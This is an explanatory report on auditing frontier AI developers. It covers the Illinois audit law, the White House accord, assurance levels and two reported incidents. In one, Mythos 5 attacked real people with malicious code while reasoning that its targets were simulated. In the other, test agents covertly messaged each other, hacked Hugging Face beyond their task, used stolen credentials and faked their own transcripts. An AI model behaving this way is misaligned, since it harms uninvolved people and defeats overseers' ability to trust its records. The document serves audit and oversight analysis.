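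According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by getting malicious code into software. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

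### Sampling a model that does not expect a test

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, concludes that auditors cannot rely on test environments alone. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Chiodo wants them to observe a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study of user identities, objects that sampling random conversations for people to evaluate "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

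Steinhardt's objection is strongest for a new model. A sample of real conversations could have exposed ChatGPT's flattering update in April 2025, but only after people had begun using it. Sampling also misses most rare harms, and all harms that arise only in situations nobody has yet met. Chiodo's worry is just as serious, because an auditor can invent any situation in a test but may not learn what the model would do if the situation were real. Hsu and Arnesen could detect the gap between tests and real use only because they had results from both.

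A method from OpenAI falls between the two positions. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the unreleased model continue them. These ordinary requests give the new model fewer signs that it is being tested, and the developer sees its replies before the public does. This partly answers Steinhardt's objection because it can reveal faults that are new to the model, though not those that come from new uses, since the conversations are old.

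Outside auditors can seldom use this method. OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually cannot share private conversations with them, so the best evidence about a model's behaviour often stays with its developer. If the developer runs the replay for an auditor, the auditor again has to trust what the developer supplies. To limit this reliance, the developer could first commit to a fingerprint of its whole log, and the auditor could then choose the conversations at random. The auditor could also compare the log with volunteers' own copies of their chats to check whether it was accurate to begin with.

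## Audits of the leading AI developers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices studying what the agents had done. A new Illinois law and an agreement with the White House will soon bring outside auditors into more of the leading AI companies, though some of the terms are still vague.

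### The attack on Hugging Face

Three researchers published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had got in. By mistake, about 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into this way. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages in the store they installed software from, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

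Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the right flag for any task. But they believed the scoring software would also read their transcripts, the records of their actions and reasoning, and fail them for using the wrong method. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags. Instead, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

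The agents also learned to falsify their own records. They found a way to show one command in a transcript while running another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators examined, contain such fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed these fakes, because it would have preserved them as they were written.

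### Seven questions and six days

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment and any collaboration. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of the test had contributed. It had contributed, because impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating.

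The terms excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how its training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could explain what the agents did, but they had no criteria by which OpenAI could pass or fail, so the work was an incident investigation rather than an audit of the company.

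The investigation was planned to take two days. For the first visit, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. To check this set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor can make a similar check with any two sets of records, but in this case both sets came from OpenAI. The agents had also gained administrator access to the message store by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, so they could have altered it. The investigators think this is unlikely.

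The auditors could not question the main model, an internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The shutdown was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most informative experiments, such as giving the same agents a task they could solve and seeing whether they still cheated.

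Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, so the investigators had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed scale of independence gives its lowest grade to an auditor whose tools use the audited model. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious or deceptive. The investigators spot-checked Sol's work, but it was well over a thousand pages long, and they cannot rule out that Sol lied to them. They also say, surely correctly, that they could not have covered so much material in six days without AI.

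### Redaction and goodwill

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of its scope and terms. The private version of the report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model.

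The investigators did get one useful protection, a front-page statement of whether OpenAI removed anything important that the text does not mention. In this case it had not. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what is important, but they would have known if the investigators had objected.

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, though the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Michael Wagner's description of the Meta election study, "independence by permission", applies here too, because an investigator who refuses payment may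 still need to be invited back.

OpenAI did not have to invite outside investigators. Goyal and colleagues note that the company did not even have to report the attack under SB 53, California's law on leading AI developers, because the law defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. They call the six-day visit the only external investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, which is different from publishing a separate report.

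### Four levels of assurance

Six months before the attack, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had proposed a much more ambitious kind of examination in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define "frontier" AI systems as those no more than a year behind the most capable. Auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, and so could benefit if companies adopted its advice. Not all 48 authors endorse every claim.

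The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, such as errors that harm a user;
- poor information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data;
- "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm.

Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm without reaching the public. The Hugging Face attack is a later example, as OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. Depending on the audit, the auditor might need access to a model's internals, details of its training and of the company's use of computing power, records of decisions, and staff. The most sensitive material could be limited to a few members of the audit team, who would read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

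To tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor does | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and draws conclusions mainly about a particular system | Matches the best current practice. Recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and takes a broader view of the company's risks | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
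| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted, and assesses the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The Hugging Face investigation was probably closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2. The investigators saw unredacted reasoning that outsiders rarely get, but they examined a single incident using data the company had collected for them. The last row of the table also matters for falsified audit evidence, because if nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, every audit today depends to some extent on the company's honesty, and each audit report should state this.

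An audit of an AI company can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine slow-changing things, such as how a company makes decisions, at regular intervals. A major release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the models for changes in behavior. Auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions were no longer met. Under this rule, a positive conclusion about ChatGPT in March 2025 might have lapsed in April, when an update made it more flattering, if somebody had noticed that the update mattered.

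### Who would pay the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm. Albert suspects X of doing this when it changed auditors under the EU's rules. People moving between an AI company and an audit firm would have to wait out a "cooling-off" period. Auditors would also choose their own criteria and measurements instead of merely confirming that a company had followed its own approach, which is largely what EY did with Facebook.

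Brundage and colleagues do not settle who should pay for audits, but they call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Insurers are one possibility. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has more reason than the developer to want a strict audit. But it is often unclear whether insurance policies cover harm from AI, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to resolve this quickly.

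They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. It could revoke the accreditation of audit firms that did poor work, which would discourage them from being too lenient even if companies went on paying them.

### The Illinois law

In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first US law requiring independent audits of large frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law requires audits of companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the yearly audits begin in 2028.

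The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the fee must be the only financial tie between them and cannot depend on the result. This stops a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again next year, which may be a stronger influence.

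The auditor has a broad formal right of access. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it published in redacted form. The Hugging Face investigators had no such legal right and depended on OpenAI's willingness to answer their requests.

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls for complying. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers more broadly to "examining model risks and mitigations". The difference could matter because the law requires each developer to write and publish its own safety framework. An auditor who checks only whether the developer has followed its framework could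 give a positive conclusion even if the framework is weak.

The developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can ask for the full report. This is more open than California's confidential child safety audits, but less open than the EU's published reports.

If the auditor finds that a company has broken the law, only the Illinois attorney general can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue. The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6%, which would be $30 million for the same company. The Illinois penalty matters less to larger developers, so protecting their reputation may be a stronger incentive.

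After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the law's requirement for risk summaries may be more useful than its yearly audit, which might take place many months later. Developers must send the state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). But Illinois largely followed California's law, so a similar attack might not count as a critical safety incident in Illinois either.

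### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

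1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

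The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies have since agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

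The companies will hire auditors a month before they have to set the standards that the auditors will presumably use. The auditors could spend that month learning about the companies. But if a company asks its new auditor to help write the standards, the auditor will later be judging its own work.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, gives a similar warning in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (Desai, 2026). She writes that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Schellman sells AI audits and would probably gain from strict rules on qualifications, especially rules that favour accredited firms. Desai's point is still correct, and she applies it to firms like her own, which she thinks should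 disclose their commercial relationships before starting work.

A bad finding under the accord goes to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. Directors have more power over a company than an outside auditor does, and may act quickly if the finding could embarrass them. But the public may never learn of the finding, since neither the accord's four layers nor the commitments with dates include publishing the auditor's report.

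### Evaluators inside the company

In his November 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei suggested placing evaluators inside AI companies as part of a plan for legislation that also included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Companies would take a bad finding far more seriously if it could lead the government to block a training run than if it could lead only to a $1 million fine.

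Even the investigators' short visits to OpenAI showed some of the practical advantages of working inside a company. They talked at length with nine OpenAI researchers. For a while they thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of a project, until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A visitor who left after two days would have published the mistake. An embedded evaluator could also watch a decision being made instead of reconstructing it later from documents.

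The main objection to embedding evaluators is capture, in which they gradually come to see things as the company does. They may eat lunch with the people they are assessing, rely on them for information and hope to work for them one day. The Hugging Face investigators felt some of this pressure after six days. A cooling-off period before evaluators could join the company would help with the last of these problems. Rotating evaluators between companies would limit friendships, but would also lose some of the knowledge that makes embedding worthwhile.

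Much also depends on who employs the evaluators. If the company picks them, pays them and decides what they may publish, they are hardly different from its own staff. If a regulator does so, they are more like government inspectors, and the company cannot get rid of them for being difficult. The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | Illinois law | White House accord | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
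| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer or a regulator, depending on the rules |
| What the public sees | A high-level summary within 30 days | No commitment to publish the findings | Depends on the contract or law |
| After a bad finding | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million | A board committee should see that the company fixes it | Under Amodei's plan, the government could block risky training |
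| When it starts | 2028 | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | No law requires it yet |

Goyal and colleagues describe a range of auditing arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators with extensive access to many outside auditors with more independence but less access. In their experiments, more queries helped most with some tasks and more access helped most with others, which suggests that both kinds of auditor are useful. A sensible system might therefore use embedded evaluators for problems that only an insider can find, and let outsiders with no ties to the company check whatever they can from its public products.

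### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". The law requires auditors who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have long experience with financial auditing standards, but most know little about testing language models. Most people who can test these models have never worked to an auditing standard, and AI companies compete to hire them.

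The usual proposal is to combine the two groups. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms subcontract or form partnerships, which EU law already allows for audits of platforms, and that the field create tiers of certification for auditors. Desai also says audits need both kinds of expertise. She cites a new service that an accountants' association launched with AIUC, an AI insurance company. It pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. AIUC has a commercial interest in such services, and two of Brundage's co-authors work there.

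Partnerships do not quickly create more experts. The accord's six signatories need auditors by the end of December 2026, and the Illinois audits will add to demand a year later. AI tools can help, as they did at OpenAI, but someone still has to recognise when the tools' summaries are wrong. If too few people can do this, a company that needs a certificate by a deadline will probably get one from whoever is available.

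A shortage of auditors would be less dangerous if they all worked to the same standard, because readers could then tell which audits fell short. The Illinois law assumes that such standards exist. The accord leaves each company to set its own minimum standards by the end of January, although the signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones. These companies may well agree on rules that all of them can easily meet. Their engineers should be involved because they know more than most regulators about which controls work, but someone else should make the final decision. Brundage and colleagues would require the government to approve the standards that their auditor of auditors enforced.

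A common standard would also have to specify how auditors should account for evaluation awareness, since a control that works in a test may fail when a model infers that it is not being observed.

### Whether these audits cover influence on users

The Hugging Face investigation did not concern how AI influences users. The agents deceived software and pressured each other, but they were not talking to the public.

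Among the schemes for regular audits, the proposal by Brundage and colleagues comes closest to covering AI's influence on people. It explicitly covers addiction and self-harm, and a false medical answer would count as unintended behaviour. Sycophancy could count as either unintended behaviour or a social effect. Political persuasion is harder to place, particularly if a company deliberately instructs its chatbot to favour one side. That would be neither unintended behaviour nor misuse by an outsider, so an auditor would have to treat it as a social effect.

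The Illinois law is mainly about catastrophic risk. An update like ChatGPT's in April 2025, which flattered millions of people, would probably not count as catastrophic, even if a few of them came to serious harm. An audit might still cover manipulation if the developer included it in the safety framework that the auditor checks. Google DeepMind's framework lists harmful manipulation, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. A company could therefore make its audit easier to pass by removing manipulation from its framework.

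The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. It also calls for companies to monitor "alignment", which roughly means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Sycophancy is a failure of alignment in this sense, since OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it. An auditor could reasonably ask what controls a company has against sycophancy. But The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as describing controls that monitor alignment "around critical areas", and a company could easily say that sycophancy is not one of them.

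Embedded evaluators might be the most useful for auditing how AI systems influence people, if their instructions allowed it. Before the April 2025 update, an evaluator inside OpenAI could have read the testers' notes and questioned the release. But an evaluator hired to look for signs of cyberattacks or bioweapons would have had no reason to read notes about a chatbot's tone.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further and includes harmful manipulation among the risks that its signatories must always assess. In the United States, California's Adam's Law will require audits of how chatbots treat children, but neither the Illinois law nor the accord clearly requires anyone to examine how chatbots influence adults. Feeds are even further outside the scope of these audits. Google and Meta signed the accord as developers of frontier models, and it does not commit them to an audit of what YouTube,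 Facebook or Instagram recommends.
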